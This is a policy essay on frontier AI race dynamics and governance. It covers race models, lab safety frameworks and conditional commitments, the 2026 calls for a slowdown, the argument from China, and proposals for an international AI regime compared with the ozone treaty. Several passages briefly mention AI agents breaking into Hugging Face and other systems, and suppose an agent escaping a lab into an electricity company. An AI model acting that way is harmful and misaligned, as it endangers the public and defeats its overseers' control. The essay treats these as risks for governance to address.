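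The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to races in which *μ* is 1.5. Each figure is the chance of disaster.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win, so it picks a middling level of safety. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, has a reason to take risks. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends partly on enmity. In the table, knowing everyone's is slightly more dangerous between bitter rivals and slightly less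 dangerous between milder ones.

The model is a better argument against boasting about test scores than against publishing safety reviews. The dangerous information in the model is about capability, which labs already advertise with every launch. It leaves out evidence that a lab's safeguards work, which rivals need in a coordination game, because its teams have no way to show each other that they are being careful.

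The percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single finishing line, while real labs release several AI systems a year and can learn from small accidents. It also leaves out any government that could stop a team. It is probably more reliable on the general point that races get more dangerous when leads are narrow, rivals are hostile and, in most cases, more teams take part. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust, though they note that secrecy about capabilities would make trust harder to build.

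### When most of the harm is abroad

A government could refuse a worthwhile precaution even if it had no rivals. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and averts $40 billion of expected loss worldwide, a fifth of which, $8 billion, would fall at home. A government that counts only its own people's losses would decline to spend $10 billion to save $8 billion, leaving the world $30 billion worse off. It would accept if more than a quarter of the loss fell at home, or if other countries, which stand to save $32 billion, paid it more than $2 billion.

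Several such governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose five countries have one lab each, and each lab imposes an expected loss of $8 billion on every one of the five unless its government pays $10 billion for the precaution. Whatever the others do, each government gains $2 billion by declining, because the precaution would save its own country only $8 billion. But when all five decline, each country faces $40 billion in expected losses, which they could all have avoided by paying $10 billion each.

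This distorts a government's decisions more for some risks than for others. Americans would probably bear much more than a fifth of the damage from an agent that attacked banks, because many of the richest targets are American. They would bear less of the damage from a model that helped a militia in another region. If the United States had to pay for harm its labs caused abroad, as it does for falling rockets, it would have to count the whole $40 billion.

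One lab's precautions can also lose their value if other labs don't take them. For this reason, Google DeepMind (2025) described security against theft as a collective-action problem. If four of five labs guard their model weights well, a thief can still steal the fifth lab's, so the four labs' spending on security makes the world only slightly safer. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls the safety of frontier models "a global public good", meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they help pay for it.

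### Promises that depend on rivals

Labs have addressed competition from less careful rivals in their safety frameworks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserved OpenAI's right to change its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

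The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a careless lab's model raises the yearly chance of a major cyberattack from 1% to 5%, and OpenAI's model with weaker safeguards would raise it to 5.5%. OpenAI could call the extra half a point small, although it would have looked large against the original 1%. DeepSeek's tiers for publishing weights have the same weakness. The requirement to announce the change is more useful, because a lab would have to defend the change in public.

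Anthropic has gone further. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference can be large. For models that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing filters and security to more kinds of misuse. It recommends that the industry as a whole be able to make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get around the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic had previously promised to meet some of the industry-wide recommendations on its own, according to GovAI's analysis of the change, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

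Anthropic argues that if a careful lab paused while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet. The argument is plausible but convenient, because any lab that thinks of itself as the responsible one can use it to justify continuing, and most labs probably think of themselves that way.

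An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. The first two situations in its table concern models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
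| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor | No specific commitment to delay |

These promises follow the theory closely. If Anthropic had a lead, it would use it for safety, like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If its competitors were careful, it would be careful too, as in a coordination game. But a close race with a careless competitor is the most dangerous situation, and in that case Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence about its rivals is clear enough to trigger the other commitments.

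### The calls to slow down

In 2026 labs and their employees began to ask for a way out of the race. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

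The statement was more cautious than its title. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

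The labs' leaders became more direct in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei called for an immediate slowdown, warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

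If every lab would slow down as long as the others did, the labs are in a coordination game and need only reassure each other. Public agreement is weak evidence of this, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to slow down and would say much the same things. Steps that require a lab to give something up are better evidence of what it wants.

Few of the steps taken in September required much sacrifice. The only measure Amodei committed Anthropic to take alone was opening the company to outside evaluators, which may make it safer but hardly slows it down. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya's complaint that Amodei was arguing for ending open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. Musk had a commercial reason to be friendly, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.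 Anthropic's request for a national law that could block unsafe models is more convincing, because the law would bind Anthropic too.

OpenAI's record is mixed. It had made the expensive decisions to pause some of its training and cancel a model. But on 29 September it announced a range of products meant to let AI act more independently in everyday life, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu.

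Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman thought labs could start on safety without waiting for an exemption or legislation. He is right about outside evaluators and shared safety standards, but it is less clear that labs could agree to hold back products. A lab's lawyers would be right to hesitate before signing such an agreement without the government's approval.

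### Does caution pay for itself?

A racing lab suffers some of the harm from its own accidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI lost training time, paid for extra monitoring and was sued by California. Altman also postponed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI would have avoided much of this if it had been more careful in June. But investors evidently still valued the company very highly, so the losses were probably too small to make racing a bad bet.

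Safety can also attract customers, as Jensen Huang suggested when he signed the Accord. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted by ABC News, would like people to judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether they are on time and how long they have gone without a crash. This argument works when the customers themselves are at risk. Airline passengers care about crashes because they are on the plane, and a hospital will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete its records.

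Customers have much less reason to pay for protecting strangers. A law firm that uses a model to draft contracts gains almost nothing if the model also refuses to help somebody make a virus. It may even prefer a competitor whose filters block fewer legitimate questions. Customers also can't see most of what happens inside a lab, where the worst incidents of 2026 took place. The market will therefore reward reliability more than catastrophe prevention, unless somebody publishes evidence that lets buyers identify careful labs.

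Still, a lab can be careful on its own if it accepts some loss. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, and OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra. Both labs were at or near the front of the field at the time and had other strong models to sell. A lab that was running out of money and had only one model left would find the same decision much harder.

### The argument from China

The US government's main reason for not slowing its labs is that China would catch up. Trump has argued that regulation would cede ground to China, and in September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, citing the New York Times). After Amodei's essay, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.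 European officials have a similar fear and have been asking whether tougher rules would hurt Europe if nobody else followed.

Labs made this argument before they called for a slowdown. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030", and notes that Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a US pause would hand power to adversaries. He finds a similar but narrower tendency in Beijing, which dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023 but kept its controls on content.

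Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". In his analysis, giving up safety rules for speed makes strategic sense only if three assumptions all hold:

- A burst of speed gives a country a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow labs down enough to matter.
- Being first brings more security than hurried development takes away.

He cites a ranking based on people's comparisons of chatbot answers as evidence against a lasting lead. The best US model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Those figures are old, and US labs have since made further advances. But the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed models by a few months, which also suggests that leads are short.

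A short lead can still be valuable. People who favour racing often expect AI to speed up AI research so much that a few months' advantage would become decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of such a race could dominate everyone else. They add that rivals who expected such dominance would have a reason to attack before the leader finished, which makes racing dangerous for the leader too. Evidence from ordinary product competition can't settle this disagreement, which is probably the most important in the debate.

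Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, but much of the research he draws on is about environmental regulation, so it is only suggestive for AI. OpenAI's new monitoring is more direct evidence of how much safety measures burden a lab. Its 20% overhead is significant but hardly enough to lose a race. Testing also takes time, but a country six months ahead can spend two months testing a model and still be four months ahead, provided that its labs train the next model meanwhile. If testing also delays the start of each new model by two months, the lead is gone after three models.

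Abiri's case is strongest on security. If a US lab rushes out a model that can find software flaws, and a Chinese lab has a similar one six months later, Americans get a six-month advantage and then face the same tool in other hands. They will be unprepared for it without rules that make companies repair their software and screen for misuse. The argument works less well for a purely military system that a government never releases, where being first could matter more. It also shows only that loosening rules is a poor way to become safer, not that every rule is worth having.

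Some people would solve the problem by slowing China down. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's policy chief, wants the United States to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to require tests of frontier models at home. Armstrong and colleagues' formula suggests that a longer lead lets the leader be more careful but enmity makes it less careful, and chip controls may increase both. If the controls widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Even if enmity stayed the same, the controls would make people safer only if US labs used some of the extra lead to be more careful, and no federal law requires them to.

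## Does acting nationally first help or hinder an international regime?

People who want labs and their home governments to bear primary responsibility usually call the arrangement temporary. Many supporters of a treaty could accept national action as a first step if it makes an international regime more likely. But if it makes a regime less likely, the temporary arrangement may become permanent.

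### Where international efforts stand

As of early December 2026, no international body can give a lab an order or demand its records. The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance don't have these powers either.

The Council of Europe's convention lets ratifying states exempt activities that protect national security. It also mostly excludes research and development on unreleased systems, the stage at which the 2026 break-ins happened. This second exclusion doesn't apply to tests that could interfere with human rights, so a state could perhaps apply the convention to an agent that reads patients' files.

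Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the most direct appeal for an international regime on 21 September. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland, they say companies should accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

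Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed the call at its launch. They included the leaders of Kenya and Australia. The office of Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had heard about the Medicare breach about two days before. The United States and China did not sign, and Britain and France had not signed at the launch. The call therefore began without support from the home government of any of the seven labs that Sexton listed in May. Most of the signatories share the risks of frontier AI but have little power over the companies that build it.

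France and Britain joined a similar effort on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as signatories. The developers promised to be able to shut their models down, including during training and internal use. The governments recognised that their laws should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". Neither point was as clear in the earlier voluntary promises.

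But the companies agreed to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. A US lab that signed has therefore promised to meet US standards, and the federal government has published hardly any. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a slightly different list of signatories, but neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks effective enforcement. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

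### What Washington and Beijing want

The United States rejected international control of AI at a Security Council meeting on 23 September, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for solidarity and equal attention to development and security. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, with talks between governments proceeding only by consensus, which would make the interim reliance on national controls permanent.

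China sounds more favourable to a regime than the United States does, and it backs the new World AI Cooperation Organization. But supporting shared governance requires little of a country until somebody asks to inspect its labs. If the analysts at Chatham House are right that China cannot accept inspectors near its model weights, the two powers object to different parts of a regime, the United States to the rules and China to the checks on compliance.

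The US and China nonetheless set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced both steps, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from Beijing. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

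Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An officer given ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but may not control it. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

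The incident channel may be more useful than the military agreement. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese lab and got into an American electricity company, a warning from Beijing within hours could help the company shut it out. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

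A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. If OpenAI had broken into a Chinese system and told Washington as late as it told Australia about Medicare, the channel would have carried no warning for weeks. For the channel to work, both countries need laws that make their labs report incidents quickly. This is a fairly strong argument that national rules help international cooperation.

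### How long an agreement can take

The talks on autonomous weapons show how slow diplomacy can be when military powers disagree. Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two years to write a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted making it so.

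If frontier AI took as long, governments would agree to start drafting in 2038, counting from the General Assembly's decision in August 2025 to set up the Global Dialogue. That estimate may be too pessimistic. The Geneva conference works by consensus, so a single state can delay the rest, and a group of willing states could move faster elsewhere. But an agreement without the United States and China would leave out most of the labs it was meant to govern.

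An interim arrangement could easily last a decade, so even people who think a treaty is the only real solution need a view on what labs and home governments should do in the meantime.

### Building a regime from national rules

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how national rules might grow into an international system. The names in the title refer to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits who may have nuclear weapons. Each country would first tighten its own rules:

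1. Labs tell the government about large training runs in advance. Later they have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they may need approval.
2. Labs report how they protect their models from theft, and the government gradually sets stricter standards.
3. Data centres report how companies are using their chips, and auditors check the reports.
4. Labs share their safety tests, independent bodies repeat them, and regulators decide whether a lab may release the model.

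An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. In Belfield's plan, it would grow out of the existing network of government testing institutes. The institutes would first run joint evaluations and agree on safeguards, then monitor compliance, and finally try inspecting data centres. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give countries without a lab a reason to join.

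Other countries would have an incentive to take part because, under a separate agreement, they could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their national rules. Belfield would start with a registry that gives each chip an identity, then track chips as they change hands. Chips may be easier to control than nuclear materials in one respect, because many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each of the goods on the nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

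One way to check for secret training is to send puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with work that nobody declared. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and a lab secretly uses 10,000 of them. If an auditor challenges 20 chips a day, her chance of missing the secret run is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$$

on the first day and less than 2% after two days. Training a frontier model takes months, so she would almost certainly notice. She would learn only that chips were busy, not what they were computing, which should make the method more acceptable to China than an inspection of model weights. It works only on chips she knows about, though, so it depends on the registry.

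*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify whole countries instead of companies. Civil aviation works somewhat like this, since international auditors check how well each country supervises its own airlines. Suppose country C loses its certificate because inspectors find that it lets a lab train models without the required tests. Certified countries could then refuse to import goods that C's companies made with AI, and refuse to sell C the chips it needs. A carmaker in C that uses AI in its designs would lose customers even though it never trained a model, so it would press its government to enforce the rules.

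This gives home governments a central role even after a regime exists, because they would still do the inspecting and punishing. The international body would check the governments. But trade threats work best against small countries. Canada could do without imports from C, but it could hardly do without most American goods.

A country with few frontier labs can also write its law to work with other countries' laws. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues take this approach in their work on a British frontier AI bill. Such a law might define a serious incident in terms other countries could copy, and accept foreign test results that meet the same standard. If Canada and Japan adopted compatible laws, the three countries would have much of a treaty's text before they started negotiating.

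Belfield acknowledges that all this may take years or decades. The plan assumes that better AI will keep requiring more computing power, and Belfield says it would be much less compelling if researchers found ways to train frontier models with far less. Offering chips as the reward would also stop working if China succeeded in building its own, because it would no longer need the certificate. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the best Nvidia chip they are allowed to buy, because China is trying to do this.

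The plan also relies on national rules getting stricter over time. When Belfield wrote, an executive order from President Biden required US companies to tell the government about very large training runs. Belfield expected such structures to create pressure to close loopholes, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He could do that in a day because it was an executive order, whereas a law passed by Congress would have been harder to remove.

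### How national rules could get in the way

National rules also give some people an interest in keeping them. A lab that has spent two years fitting its paperwork to Californian law will not want to start again under a treaty. Officials may be even more reluctant, because a serious treaty would require the US government to share the power it used against Anthropic in June, or at least explain how it used it.

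Countries also tend to want everyone else to adopt the rules they already have. The EU and California use different thresholds of computing power, and China tests for different things altogether. Each government could arrive at a negotiation with a different draft and a domestic industry that prefers it. The longer they wait to negotiate, the more each would have to change its own rules to reach an agreement.

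National action could also make a treaty seem less urgent. The Accord's signatories will soon have external auditors. A US senator who hears that every major American lab has passed its audit may see little reason to push for a treaty, even though the labs wrote the standards. Voters in other countries might worry less too, because they will hear about the audits but not about what the auditors were allowed to check.

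Events in 2026 give this argument only limited support. The United States rejected international controls on 23 September, six days before the companies signed the Accord, so the Accord cannot have caused the refusal. Trump's objections were about China and American leadership, and he would probably have held them even if no lab had promised anything. Still, the Accord gives him another reason to say that a treaty is unnecessary.

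Chatham House's analysts think it may take a crisis to change the two powers' minds. This is plausible because governments have often agreed on safety rules only after a disaster. But a crisis can also produce more national rules. Within ten weeks of OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, Finland and Norway called for an international institution, while the White House invited six companies to check themselves. Australia responded to the Medicare breach partly by planning national standards.

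Waiting for a crisis is also a poor plan, because the crisis might be the catastrophe the regime was supposed to prevent. A government that expects a crisis could prepare by building the testing institutes and incident channels that a treaty would need. On that view, national and international work compete less than either side tends to assume.

### Starting with a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that national rules, however good, are not enough. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that they give the same reasons: the harm crosses borders, competition tempts states to neglect safety, and nobody can verify compliance without cooperation because the chips pass through a global supply chain.

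The proposed treaty would set a threshold of computing power for training AI models. A lab that wanted to train a model above it would have to accept audits of the model, the lab's protection against theft and the way its managers handle risk. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause the work if it judged the risk unacceptable. Under this treaty, a foreign institute could have had a say in whether OpenAI's hacking test continued after the alarm in June.

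Setting the computing threshold for a treaty is a serious problem. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start control at anything from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range. One draft, by Tolga Bilge, would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25 operations. By Belfield's figures, that is only about 25% more than OpenAI used for GPT-4, which was released in 2023 and is now badly out of date. Labs have been selling models trained well above that limit for some time, so Washington seems very unlikely to agree to it. A treaty that set the threshold near today's largest training runs would be easier to sign, but would need frequent revision as labs learned to train equally capable models with less computing power.

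Auditing the models is even harder. The British institute said in 2024 that its tests could not yet certify that a system was safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that cannot answer questions about making a virus is probably no help to a terrorist, but one that answers them well may still be unable to guide a beginner through the work. To settle the matter, he suggests a trial comparing non-experts who use the model with non-experts who work without it.

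A treaty would have to decide whether inspectors must prove that a model is dangerous or the lab must prove that it is safe. If the burden fell on inspectors, most training would go ahead, because proof of danger is rare before something goes wrong. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who wrote some of the strictest proposals, would put the burden on the lab. Under a strict version of this rule, Anthropic would probably have had to stop, since its risk report did not satisfy METR's reviewers.

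Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain the process of developing and releasing frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. This avoids some of the difficulty of verification, because it is easier to establish what a lab did than what its model might do. An inspector could check that a lab had cut its test agents off from the internet even if she could not measure the agents' intentions. But a lab can follow every required step and still produce a dangerous model, especially if the UN panel's more worrying explanation of the Hugging Face break-in is right.

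| Plan | What outsiders check | What happens to those who don't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | National rules and data centres | The country cannot import advanced chips |
| Trager and colleagues | How well each government supervises its labs | Certified countries restrict trade |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Large models, security and management inside labs | The institutes can pause the work |

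The last plan would act most directly on a dangerous lab, but it would require a state to let foreigners stop its own companies. That is a lot to ask of two governments that have so far agreed only on an incident channel. Dario Amodei suggested an easier start to the Security Council in September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for states to evaluate frontier models and verify claims about them.

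Verifying a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons matters more than the ban itself. States agreed to give up these weapons in a 1972 convention that has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after it joined. Without verification, states could easily sign an AI ban and then break it.

### How it went with the ozone layer

Both sides can test their arguments against the history of protecting the ozone layer, where national rules came before a successful treaty. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, while the European Community capped its capacity to produce CFCs and made a smaller cut in their use in sprays.

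For several years, the results were much as critics of national action would expect. Many Americans thought the ban had solved the problem. DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when stricter rules no longer seemed likely. World production fell at first, then grew again as industry found other uses for the gases.

When governments began to negotiate, the Americans and their allies wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans, while the Europeans wanted a worldwide cap on production capacity. Each side proposed what it had already done at home, so its own plan would have cost it almost nothing. They could not agree, and the convention they signed in Vienna in 1985 contained no limits.

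National law then helped to break the deadlock. An American environmental group had sued the US government to force further regulation of CFCs, and the case ended with a deadline in 1987. American producers now risked strict rules at home that would not apply to their European competitors. In 1986 their trade association and DuPont backed international limits. The following year, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996 and created a fund to pay poorer countries' costs, and every UN member has since joined the protocol.

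The threat of a new national rule seems to have done more for the treaty than the existing spray-can ban. After a few years the ban cost producers little and gave them no reason to want the same for others, but a costly new rule did give them a reason. The parallel for AI would be a US law that made labs delay dangerous models, since American companies would then want Chinese and European ones to face the same delay. The Accord is more like the spray-can ban once it was in force, because its signatories can accept it whether or not anyone else signs.

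British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, two months after the Vienna convention. The hole alarmed the public, but firm proof that CFCs had caused it came only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, so they could respond by tightening an existing agreement. This supports Chatham House's view about crises, though a crisis probably achieves more when there is already a treaty, or at least working institutions, to build on.

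An international regime is harder to build for frontier AI than it was for CFCs. CFCs gave no country a military advantage, and the companies that made them could sell the substitutes. The US government also expected the benefits to its own people, mainly from fewer skin cancers, to far exceed the costs, so it had good reason to act even if other countries did not. Air samples could also reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists used them to discover that somebody was producing a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the discovery. Air samples can't reveal a secret training run, so an AI treaty would need something like Belfield's registry.

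Two provisions of the Montreal Protocol could still work for AI. Members had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which is close to what Trager and colleagues propose. The protocol also took effect only after countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's use had ratified it, so no government had to fear acting alone. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers, so a two-thirds rule based on that computing power could not be met without American consent.

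When Congress gave the government power to regulate CFCs in 1977, it also told the president to seek international agreements on them. A similar clause in a federal AI law would give officials a duty to seek agreements and Congress a reason to ask about their progress, though it would not force China to negotiate. The terms reported from the Senate talks in September included no such clause.
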